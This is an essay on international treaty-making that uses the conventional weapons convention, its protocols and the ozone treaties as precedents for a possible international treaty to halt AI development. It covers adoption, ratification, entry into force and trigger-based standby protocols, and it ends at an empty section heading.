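# Framework conventions and standby protocols as a model for an AI halt treaty

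## How a general treaty becomes a binding limit

An AI halt is an internationally agreed stop to the training or development of AI systems above a stated level. The level might be an amount of computing power used in training, or a score on tests of what a system can do. States that would refuse a halt today might still accept that they could need one later. Could they agree on the text now and leave it inactive until then?

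Since the 1970s, states have often handled contested problems in two steps. They first agree on a framework convention, which sets aims, general duties and institutions. They then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties for the states that join them. Governments have regulated weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases this way. The time they took to get from the general treaty to a binding limit is some of the best evidence on how fast a halt could follow a general agreement on AI. Treaties that states completed and then left unused provide evidence on whether a finished text stays usable.

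### From negotiation to the first limit

Suppose sixty states want to cut their use of an industrial solvent that poisons groundwater. Their delegates negotiate for two years and adopt a treaty on 1 June 2030. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the "form and content" of a text. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) codifies how states make treaties. Under its default rule, a conference can adopt a text with the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, so forty votes would be enough here. Delegates may instead work by consensus, which lets any state block a decision by formally objecting, so a single solvent-producing state could prevent adoption.

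Adopting a treaty settles its wording and brings its procedural clauses into effect, but does not oblige any state to cut anything. The United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) explains that the rules on how states consent and how the treaty enters into force have to apply at once, because states need them to complete those steps.

Governments then sign. In a treaty of this kind, a signature shows that a state is willing to continue the process, but does not yet express consent to the limits. Signing also imposes one modest duty. Until the state makes clear that it will not join, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The scope of that duty is debatable. Building a large new solvent plant in 2031 might breach it, but running the old plants at their usual rate probably would not.

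A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. "Ratification" here also covers acceptance, approval and accession, which have the same legal effect. The gap between signature and ratification is meant to give governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. In the United States, for example, a president who submits a treaty to the Senate needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

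A treaty enters into force, and begins to bind the states that have ratified it, once the conditions in its text are met. The solvent treaty enters into force ninety days after the thirtieth ratification. The thirtieth government deposits its ratification on 3 March 2033, so the treaty enters into force on 1 June. The other thirty states have no obligations under it, because a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent. The thirty parties do not have to reduce their solvent use that summer, because the deadline for halving it is 1 January 2036. This requirement is the first binding limit, meaning a specific restriction that a state must legally meet from a stated date. It applies five years and seven months after the delegates adopted the text, even though no government in this example delayed.

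The threshold for entry into force can determine whether a treaty succeeds. Negotiators can require acceptance by a set number of states, or by states that account for a set share of the activity the treaty covers. The founding terms of the International Copper Study Group, one of the United Nations handbook's examples, required acceptance by states with at least 80 percent of the copper trade, and those of its jute counterpart required 60 percent. Under the copper rule, states with a little over a fifth of the trade could keep the terms out of force by doing nothing. Requiring only a small number of states avoids that problem, but the treaty can then enter into force without the states whose conduct matters most. An AI halt treaty would face the same choice, and it would stop very little if it entered into force without the countries where developers train the largest systems.

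Even an uncontroversial treaty can take more than ten years to enter into force. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 22 May 1969, and it took effect on 27 January 1980.

### The parts of a framework convention

Suppose that in 2030 the sixty states cannot agree to halve their use of the solvent, because some doubt the science and others want money for substitutes. They can still adopt a framework convention that commits them to protect groundwater, share measurements and meet every year. They can leave the halving to a protocol.

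*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas's study of whether AI needs a framework convention, defines such conventions by this two-step process. The first treaty contains "initially underspecified obligations", and later protocols specify them. Framework conventions have no legal definition or fixed model, as *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (Matz-Lück, 2009) points out, but their usual parts are easy to recognise. The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change has all of them, and IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* helps readers find the articles that contain most of them.

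A framework convention opens with aims that also apply to its later protocols, then sets general duties, usually to "take measures" or develop policies towards those aims. The climate convention then creates a conference of the parties (Article 7), the regular meeting at which member states take decisions, and a secretariat (Article 8) that handles the administration. Gehring's *International Environmental Regimes* describes how such conferences become permanent forums for negotiating new instruments. States therefore do not have to convene a new diplomatic conference for each addition.

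Finally, Article 17 of the climate convention sets the rules for adding protocols. The conference of the parties may adopt a protocol at any ordinary session if the secretariat has sent the parties the proposed text at least six months earlier. Each protocol sets its own conditions for entry into force. Only parties to the convention may join a protocol, so a state outside the framework must accept two treaties before a protocol can bind it. This restriction is common, according to Villalobos and Maas.

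The general duties in a framework convention are law from the day it enters into force, but they may not limit what states do in practice. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, distinguish several senses of "binding": an agreement may have the legal form of a treaty, use mandatory language ("shall" rather than "should"), be precise, or provide for checking compliance. A text can have one of these qualities without the others. The climate convention is a treaty, yet Article 4.2(b) contains only an "aim" of returning emissions to 1990 levels. The Ramsar Convention requires states to promote the "wise use" of wetlands, but the parties had to work out what that meant in later decisions. Similarly, a duty to "develop AI responsibly" would be binding in legal form but would not require anyone to stop a training run.

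Some frameworks are hybrids. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, an example Villalobos and Maas take from Matz-Lück, set detailed duties on transporting waste and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Negotiators can therefore write strict rules into the first treaty wherever they already agree.

### Why states take two steps

The simplest argument is that states should not let disputes over some points delay agreement on the rest. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), published in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* while governments were preparing the tobacco treaty, argues that dividing the obligations into smaller pieces makes each more manageable, and that no single document then has to resolve every issue.

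Bodansky and Diringer give four reasons why international regimes tend to grow by stages. One is that political agreement about whether a problem exists takes time. When European and North American states adopted a convention on long-range air pollution in 1979, they had little agreement on how severe acid rain was or what to do about it, so they set up monitoring and research instead of emission limits. The findings reduced the uncertainty, helped persuade governments to act, and prepared the way for detailed protocols on individual pollutants.

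Stages also let states try a scheme voluntarily before they make it law, as they did with exports of hazardous chemicals. Another reason for stages is that a regime has to change as knowledge changes. The last reason is that states rarely trust an institution with real power until they have seen it at work. After adopting the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950, governments took eight years to set up its court, which had issued only nine judgments by 1970. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year.

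Matz-Lück describes a similar division, in which the framework sets out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, while parallel or later agreements set out detailed rules and specific targets. Bodansky (2005), in *The International Climate Change Regime*, likens the climate convention to a constitution. The Kyoto Protocol supplemented the convention by requiring industrialised countries to cut emissions.

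The United Nations guide says that protocols under a framework allow "a more simplified and accelerated treaty-making process". But Matz-Lück points out that protocols fall under the same law of treaties as any other agreement, so they are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible. Each must be adopted and ratified separately, and has its own threshold for entry into force. Bodansky and Diringer also argue that regimes need not evolve at all. They defend gradual growth in climate law as the most politically promising course, but concede that it might be too slow to prevent catastrophe.

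A halt kept in reserve would fit this reasoning only in part. States usually put off writing the limit until they know more and trust one another more. With a halt written in advance, they would have to settle the hardest text first and postpone only its operation. They would still gain from a working conference and secretariat, but they would lose much of the ease that comes from leaving the disputed numbers for later. The idea is worth examining because promising to stop under some future condition may prove much easier than promising to stop now, which could make up for that loss.

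### What "dormant" can mean

A dormant instrument is an agreed text whose duties are not yet in effect, but people use "dormant" loosely to describe three quite different situations.

A treaty that states have adopted may never gather enough ratifications to enter into force. For example, states completed the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* in March 1986, and it was still not in force in 2024. Such a treaty has a settled text and perhaps many signatures, but in an emergency more governments would still have to obtain approval at home, and any waiting period in the text would still have to run.

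States can partly avoid this delay by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. This would be a serious weakness in a halt treaty, because the state closest to a breakthrough would be the most tempted to give notice.

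A treaty can also be in force while some of its duties do not yet apply. Those duties take effect only after a trigger, which can be an event, a measurement or a decision. For example, all sixty states might ratify a solvent protocol with a total ban that begins only when the average concentration in groundwater passes a stated figure. Until then, the factories run as before. A standby protocol is one that states deliberately keep dormant in this way after they have consented to it and their parliaments have voted.

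Lastly, "dormant" sometimes describes a draft that negotiators have worked out but no government has signed. Such a draft meets the definition above only if states have adopted it. An unadopted draft has no legal effect. It may save months of drafting in a crisis, but any government can reopen any line of it, and states must still adopt it and complete every later step.

Of these, only the treaty already in force can bind states on the day of the trigger, and then only its parties, and only if the trigger works without a new round of consent. If the ban began only once every party had ratified a further decision, it would be held up in the same way as a treaty still short of ratifications. Later changes to the limit raise the same difficulty, because an amendment to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. If a halt set its limit too high in 2027, lowering it might take years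 of fresh ratifications unless the original text provided a quicker way.

### Four intervals

Comparing treaty systems requires a fixed set of dates. In the solvent example, suppose the states adopt their framework on 1 June 2030 and the protocol on 1 June 2034. The protocol enters into force in June 2037, and its first limit takes effect on 1 January 2040.

| Interval | Solvent example | Length |
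|---|---|---|
| Framework adoption to protocol adoption | June 2030 to June 2034 | 4 years |
| Protocol adoption to entry into force | June 2034 to June 2037 | 3 years |
| Entry into force to first binding limit | June 2037 to January 2040 | 2 years 7 months |
| Total | June 2030 to January 2040 | 9 years 7 months |

The causes of delay differ from row to row. Disagreement among governments accounts for most of the four years before the protocol. The next three years of delay depend on domestic politics and on how high the negotiators set the threshold. The final wait is usually a deliberate grace period that lets industry adapt.

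The time between a framework convention and its protocol depends on where the count starts. Villalobos and Maas count from one entry into force to the next, which puts the Kyoto Protocol eleven years after the climate convention. Counting from the convention's adoption in May 1992, rather than its entry into force in March 1994, adds nearly two years. The choice makes a larger difference for the ozone treaties. States adopted the 1985 framework and the 1987 Montreal Protocol two and a half years apart, but the two entered into force within four months of each other. Adoption is the better starting point here because it marks when governments first had an agreed general text.

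With a standby protocol, states would try to complete the first two intervals before any emergency. The third would then have no fixed length, since the protocol could be in force for decades before a trigger. In a crisis, the part of the third interval that would matter is the time from the trigger to the day developers must stop.

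## The conventional weapons convention and its protocols, 1980 to 2011

Governments can adopt a framework and its first limits on the same day, rather than years apart. On 10 October 1980, a conference in Geneva adopted the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) together with three protocols. Diplomats usually call it the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It covers weapons, other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, that may injure soldiers excessively or strike civilians indiscriminately.

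The convention's eleven articles mostly cover how states join, amend and leave it, and all the limits on weapons are in its protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can add others later. The convention was to enter into force six months after the twentieth ratification, and each protocol six months after twenty states had consented to it. A party can leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict or occupation is over.

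Governments need to accept only two protocols to join the convention, so they can avoid limits they dislike. The United States joined in March 1995 with Protocols I and II and did not accept Protocol III until January 2009, according to the United Nations treaty register. Israel has accepted two of the original three protocols.

| Text | Adopted | Time since the convention's adoption | In force | Adoption to entry into force |
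|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention and Protocols I to III | 10 October 1980 | None | 2 December 1983 | 3 years 2 months |
| Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | 13 October 1995 | 15 years | 30 July 1998 | 2 years 10 months |
| Amended Protocol II (mines) | 3 May 1996 | 15 years 7 months | 3 December 1998 | 2 years 7 months |
| Protocol V (explosive remnants of war) | 28 November 2003 | 23 years 2 months | 12 November 2006 | Just under 3 years |

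States adopted the framework and its first limits together, so they had binding rules a little over three years later. Each later text also took about three years to enter into force, even though it needed only twenty states to accept it. The long delays came before adoption, while governments were trying to agree on a text.

### What states could agree on in 1980

*The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Mathews 2001) traces the treaty to growing concern during the Indochina war about weapons such as napalm, herbicides and cluster bombs. At a diplomatic conference on the laws of war between 1974 and 1977, neutral European states such as Sweden and developing states such as Egypt and Mexico pressed for bans. The United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies either opposed limits on high-technology weapons or wanted to discuss them elsewhere. The conference could settle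 other matters by a two-thirds vote, but it decided weapons questions by consensus, as did the United Nations conference that took over the work.

When delegates saw that they would agree on only a few kinds of weapon, they made the treaty a framework so that later conferences could add rules on others. Like the Basel Convention, it was a hybrid, a framework that also had specific rules from the start. Those rules covered the weapons on which states already agreed.

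The treaty's proponents had wanted much stronger rules. They had sought a ban on a range of fragmentation weapons, but Protocol I bans only weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect. They had also wanted to abolish anti-personnel mines and incendiary weapons, but Protocol II only regulated how armies use mines and booby traps, and Protocol III banned incendiary attacks on civilians. Eight states proposed a committee of experts to look into compliance, but this also failed to get consensus. When China signed, it complained that the lack of verification weakened the treaty's binding force.

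The original convention also had no regular conference of the parties. If nobody had convened a conference within ten years of the convention's entry into force, any single party could ask for one. Few governments showed much interest, and only 29 states had joined by the end of 1991. Mathews calls the convention of the 1980s "a neglected treaty".

### The ban on blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The effort that eventually succeeded began at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, where Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding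 Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an insider's account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

The ICRC then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991, at which experts examined how battlefield lasers damage the eye and how sudden blindness compares with other war injuries. Opponents of regulation had argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. At the last meeting, most participants favoured adding a protocol to the 1980 convention.

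They needed a conference to do that. France requested one in February 1993, but it wanted to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to keep the agenda open to new protocols. At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke favored a ban. By January 1995, twenty-five countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. The conference seemed likely to require consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the protocol.

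The American position changed within eight months. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a portable laser at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. It was now hard to believe that such weapons were still a distant prospect, or that only a few armies would have them. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and the Pentagon began a review. On 31 July, fifty-one members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry that they dreaded the day when American troops would come home blind. Mathews credits this argument, that a ban would protect the country's own soldiers, with changing the government's mind. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed specifically to blind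 the unaided eye permanently, and that it would support negotiations on a ban.

The United States may not have given up much. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the country had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, by some estimates, without getting one system fully into service. After interviewing people in the programmes, the organisation concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. Human Rights Watch had a reason to reach that conclusion because it was campaigning for a ban, but the Pentagon's behaviour is consistent with it. The Army signed a contract for fifty rifle-mounted lasers the day before Perry's announcement, then cancelled the programme in October while delegates were meeting in Vienna.

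The delegates allotted four half-day sessions to lasers and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions. France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded delegates to spell out the broader meaning.

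Other parts of the text are narrower. The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, which excludes vision through binoculars or a gunsight. Article 3 also exempts incidental blinding by legitimate military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. Yet a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact, and the lenses focus the beam on the user's retina. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could fairly call such an injury incidental, though the wording is loose enough that a government could still make that claim.

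An earlier draft of the protocol on blinding lasers had a general rule against using any laser to blind people permanently. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers using ordinary rangefinders could then face war-crimes charges, so Article 2 instead requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, so the protocol prohibits only use and transfer. This limits the protocol's value as a precedent for an AI halt, which would have to restrict development.

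The ban had some effect before it became law. Besides the American cancellation, Doswald-Beck found indications that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from sale. An ICRC statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) called this the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed in battle. That is broadly right, although British warships had carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s, and American military intelligence thought lasers had probably injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. Work on related weapons also continued. In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon how its development of dazzling lasers fitted its own policy. The United States changed its policy more than thirteen years before it consented to be bound by the protocol, which it did on 21 January 2009, according to the list of parties in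 the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*.

### The mine rules and the Ottawa treaty

The Vienna conference dealt mainly with landmines, and delegates failed to reach agreement on them. By estimates at the time, anti-personnel mines killed or severely injured up to 27,000 people a year, most of them civilians. About twenty states wanted a total ban at first, and forty did by the end of the negotiations. Several military powers refused to give up the weapon but were willing to tighten Protocol II. Some governments that preferred a ban settled for tighter rules because they knew a ban could not win consensus.

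Negotiators needed two extra sessions to agree even on tighter rules. The amended protocol of 3 May 1996 covers civil wars as well as wars between states. It bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and allows long-lived mines only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. It also restricts transfers, requires states to punish violations and provides for an annual conference. But it still allows armies to use mines, and the ICRC called the result "woefully inadequate".

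The states that wanted a ban then negotiated one without waiting for the others. They concluded the Ottawa treaty on 18 September 1997, sixteen months after the amended protocol was adopted, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999, only three months after the protocol did. Mathews reports that by the end of June 2001, 117 states had ratified the Ottawa treaty and 59 had accepted the amended protocol. Several important producers, users and exporters of mines remained outside the Ottawa treaty.

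### Cluster munitions

The parties did agree on one more protocol, Protocol V, in 2003. It makes each party to a conflict responsible for clearing unexploded munitions from territory it controls once the fighting ends, according to *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War* by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The UN Information Service's *New International Agreement Protects Civilians from Explosive Remnants of War* (2006) reports that the protocol took effect that year. The protocol requires cleanup and information sharing but does not ban the weapons that leave the remnants.

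Cluster munitions are among the worst sources of such remnants. They are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, some of which don't explode until a civilian disturbs them. Norway eventually started separate negotiations on a treaty. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* recounts that the United States responded in 2007 by reversing its position and calling for talks within the 1980 convention. In 2008 the states in the Norwegian process completed the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Talks under the older convention continued for three more years, mainly to reach the producers that had stayed away.

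Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that the final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. States could have delayed meeting the safety standards for newer weapons by twelve years. American officials said the ban would cover more than two million of their munitions. Ukraine expected to lose over 60 percent of its 700,000-ton stockpile. Opponents replied that armies were unlikely to use such old weapons and that the text would in effect approve the newer ones.

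The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) describes how a proposed protocol on cluster munitions failed on the afternoon of 25 November 2011, the last day of a two-week review conference. The United States offered late amendments that removed most references to using the weapons, so that the protocol would not seem to authorise their use. After a fifty-minute break, Costa Rica announced on behalf of fifty states that there was no consensus. The president asked whether any party opposed the amended text. Honduras expressed surprise at the question because it had just opposed the text, and the conference deleted the protocol from its decisions. The conference also did not authorise any further work on cluster munitions, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*.

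Israel complained, correctly, that some of the objectors did not belong to the convention. Afghanistan, Lebanon and Zambia, for example, were among the fifty but joined the convention only later. But the convention allows every state at such a conference to take full part in considering a new protocol.

Some supporters of the 2008 ban were open to a second agreement. The Irish government told its parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), that it had seen value in binding commitments for states not ready to accept the ban, provided the two treaties were compatible. Australia and Germany were also willing to work with the draft. But Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken the ban and the proposal's defeat as a success.

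### How consensus shaped the results

Under Article 8 of the convention, states can adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which the 1980 conference adopted by consensus, as Rivasseau notes in *The Past and Future of the CCW*. The convention's text does not mention consensus, but by 2011 the rules of procedure required it.

The 2011 dispute suggests that states need this protection, even though they can stay out of a protocol they dislike, because they also care about the standard it sets for everyone else. Ban supporters had already accepted stricter limits than the draft's, but they objected to it because they thought a weaker text would make newer cluster munitions respectable. France, which had joined the ban, disagreed and compared the draft to a ceiling on gas emissions, which does not legitimize pollution up to that level. Israel argued that states outside the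 2008 treaty would now face no specific limits on cluster munitions.

The consensus rule had earlier favoured the military powers. In 1980 and 1996 they could restrict the text to what they would accept, and supporters of stronger limits had to choose between a weak protocol and none. Once those supporters had their own treaty, they could reject a weak protocol.

Mathews defends the convention by arguing that weak rules can still matter if the right states accept them. Most of the military powers that resisted strong limits in the 1970s had joined by 2001, and the amended mine protocol could regulate those that refused to join the Ottawa treaty. If every supplier of mines obeyed the protocol's transfer rules, that alone could greatly reduce the supply. Mathews attributes the convention's poor record mainly to states that stayed out or ignored it, and argues that its provisions would have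 prevented much suffering if states had followed them.

The critics blame the way the convention produces its rules. Article 36's *The CCW and the history of controlling conventional weapons* points to humanitarian proposals that states rejected or diluted under pressure from military powers. Mathews's own account partly supports the critics, because it lists the lack of compliance monitoring among the reasons the mine rules failed in the 1980s. Negotiators had proposed monitoring but dropped it for lack of consensus, so the poor compliance was partly a result of the text.

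The claim that consensus brought wide membership also needs qualifying. In mid-2001 the convention had 85 parties after two decades, while the Ottawa treaty had 117 after less than four years. The convention's advantage was that its parties included China, India, Russia and the United States, which could join knowing that other states could not adopt a new protocol over their objections. The protocols have fewer parties than the convention. According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 126 states belonged to the convention in July 2023, but only 106 had accepted the amended mine rules and 97 Protocol V.

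## From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1989

Governments protecting the ozone layer moved much faster than those in the weapons convention, which went fifteen years without a new protocol. They adopted a framework convention that set no limits in March 1985 and a protocol in September 1987, and the first limit took effect in July 1989.

The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Senate testimony by the former chief American negotiator, traces the concern to two hypotheses. In 1973 two researchers proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs reach the stratosphere intact, where radiation breaks them down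 and releases chlorine. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Some CFCs last more than a century, so ozone loss would continue long after emissions stopped.

### The failure in Vienna

Thirty-six states met in Vienna from 18 to 22 March 1985 for talks run by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). They adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, but a working group had failed to finish the protocol on CFCs meant to accompany it. The convention, published in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), requires parties to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research, but it sets no numerical limit on any chemical.

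Governments disagreed about what to control. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays, according to the student essay *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). By early 1985 these countries, known as the Toronto Group, were proposing that each state choose one of four measures. Three would steeply cut the use of CFCs in aerosols, and the fourth would cut total CFC use by 20 percent. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity and a 30 percent cut in aerosol use.

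The European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) used sales figures to argue against the menu of options. Between 1976 and 1983, the main producers' sales for aerosols fell by 51 percent, but sales for other uses grew by about 4.5 percent a year. Even if other uses grew by only 3 percent a year and aerosol use stayed flat, production would triple before 2030.

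That was a good argument against controlling only spray cans, but the Community's proposed cap on production capacity was loose. Its factories were running at about 65 percent of capacity, so they could raise output by half before reaching the cap. The Commission thought they might reach it by 2000. Each side was asking others to do roughly what it had already done at home, since the Community had its capacity limit and the Americans had largely given up CFC sprays.

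The delegates did agree on how to resume negotiations on a protocol. In a resolution adopted with the convention, they asked UNEP to convene a new working group, called for a workshop on control measures and their costs, and authorised a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". But Japan's delegation said in UNEP's *Declarations made at the time of adoption of the Final Act* (1985) that governments should wait for the next scientific review before deciding whether to continue work on a protocol.

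In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985), the European Commission scheduled a full review of its CFC policy for the second half of 1986, so that member states would have the results before the resumed negotiations ended.

### The ozone hole and the workshops

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes their paper as finding that CFCs were to blame. According to Benedick, however, most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Researchers did not establish the link to CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had adopted the protocol.

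The discovery also shows how a treaty trigger that depends on measurements can fail. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, and then ozone collapsed. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings far below what the models predicted. A trigger based on that satellite data would not have been activated.

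The first half of the workshop took place in Rome in May 1986. UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986) notes that organisers had sent more than 170 requests for data and received 18 replies. An American consultant proposed three growth rates for CFC use up to 2050, between 1.2 and 3.8 percent a year. British officials and European industry representatives objected that nobody could forecast so far ahead. Participants finally accepted a range of 0 to 5 percent a year for modelling. Over 65 years, that range runs from no growth to a nearly 24-fold increase.

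Benedick chaired the second half of the workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and told participants that they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), one researcher modelled caps on production and limits on particular uses, the approaches favoured by the two camps in 1985, and found that neither would adequately restrain the build-up of chlorine. Another found that early controls would be cheaper than delay if ozone depletion was likely, but more expensive if it was unlikely.

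American industry shifted its position in the same month, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls, though not an end to CFCs. DuPont, a major producer, and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries endorsed a phaseout in 1988, according to the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011), which summarises a 1993 study by Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy.

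### Nine months of negotiation

Formal talks opened in Geneva in December 1986. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that the United States called for a freeze followed by scheduled cuts of up to 95 percent, with regular reviews of the science. The European Community suggested holding production of the two main CFCs at about the 1986 level while research continued, which was a concession because its earlier cap would have let output grow. One delegate warned that a freeze on production would give existing producers a monopoly, and delegates from developing countries objected that both main approaches were unfair to them.

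According to UNEP's record, the Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang, reported at the third session in April 1987 that governments had become more willing to accept cuts and more aware that they had to settle how to handle trade with states outside the protocol. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2002), Andersen and Sarma's history of the United Nations' work on ozone, calls this the "breakthrough" session in its contents list. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, then held informal consultations in Brussels at the end of June and inserted the figures for the control measures into the draft himself, according to a note UNEP attached to the text.

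The United States nearly abandoned its position that year. Opponents inside the administration tried to reverse it and have Benedick dismissed, and argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. After Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed this argument, President Reagan personally reaffirmed support for strong controls.

Fifty-five states and the European Community met in Montreal on 14 September 1987. They adopted the protocol two days later, and the Community and twenty-four of the states signed it that day.

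### What the protocol required

The original protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals containing bromine. Its text and ratification dates appear in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

| Control, compared with 1986 levels | Start | Start for eligible developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
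| Halon freeze | 1 January 1992 | 1 January 2002 |
| 20 percent cut in CFCs | 1 July 1993 | 1 July 2003 |
| 50 percent cut in CFCs | 1 July 1998 | 1 July 2008 |

Each limit applied to a weighted total. Parties multiplied the tonnage of each chemical by its estimated power to destroy ozone, then added the results for the group. CFC-12 had a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that gave up 8 tonnes of CFC-12 could use 10 more tonnes of CFC-113. Governments could therefore decide which uses to cut first.

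The limits covered both production and consumption, which the protocol defined as production plus imports minus exports. The Community had wanted to control production, while the American draft had used a measure close to consumption. Parties could produce slightly more than their limit, mainly to supply developing countries. The 50 percent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

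Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that figure. These countries had caused little of the problem, and an Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks that it was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution.

The protocol restricted trade with non-parties, which made staying out less attractive because a producer outside it would lose export markets. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and other parties had to count such exports as part of their own consumption. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-parties,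 then consider restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Parties could still import from a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it was complying fully with the protocol's limits and trade rules.

Negotiators set 1 January 1989 as the date the Montreal Protocol would enter into force, on two conditions. At least eleven states or regional organisations, together representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, had to ratify it. The Vienna Convention also had to receive the twenty ratifications it needed to enter into force. States with just over a third of consumption could therefore have blocked the protocol.

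The big consumers ratified in time. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously in March 1988, which Reagan celebrated in his statement on ratification, quoted in Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2019). The United States deposited its ratification that April. Japan followed in September and the Soviet Union in November. On 16 December, sixteen days before the deadline, the European Community and seven of its members, including Britain, Italy and West Germany, deposited their ratifications together.

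### The four intervals

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Framework adoption to protocol adoption | 22 March 1985 to 16 September 1987 | Just under 2 years 6 months |
| Protocol adoption to entry into force | 16 September 1987 to 1 January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Entry into force to first binding limit | 1 January 1989 to 1 July 1989 | 6 months |
| Total | 22 March 1985 to 1 July 1989 | 4 years 3 months |

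Counting from the Vienna Convention to the first limit on CFCs makes the process look quicker than it was, because that limit only held CFCs at their 1986 level. Under the original timetable, the first cut came more than eight years after the convention and the 50 percent cut more than thirteen years after, though the parties later brought the cuts forward. The count also leaves out the years before Vienna. UNEP's governing council set up a negotiating group in 1981, and governments had begun discussing specific CFC controls by 1983. Counting from 1981, the freeze took about eight years.

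### What the framework contributed

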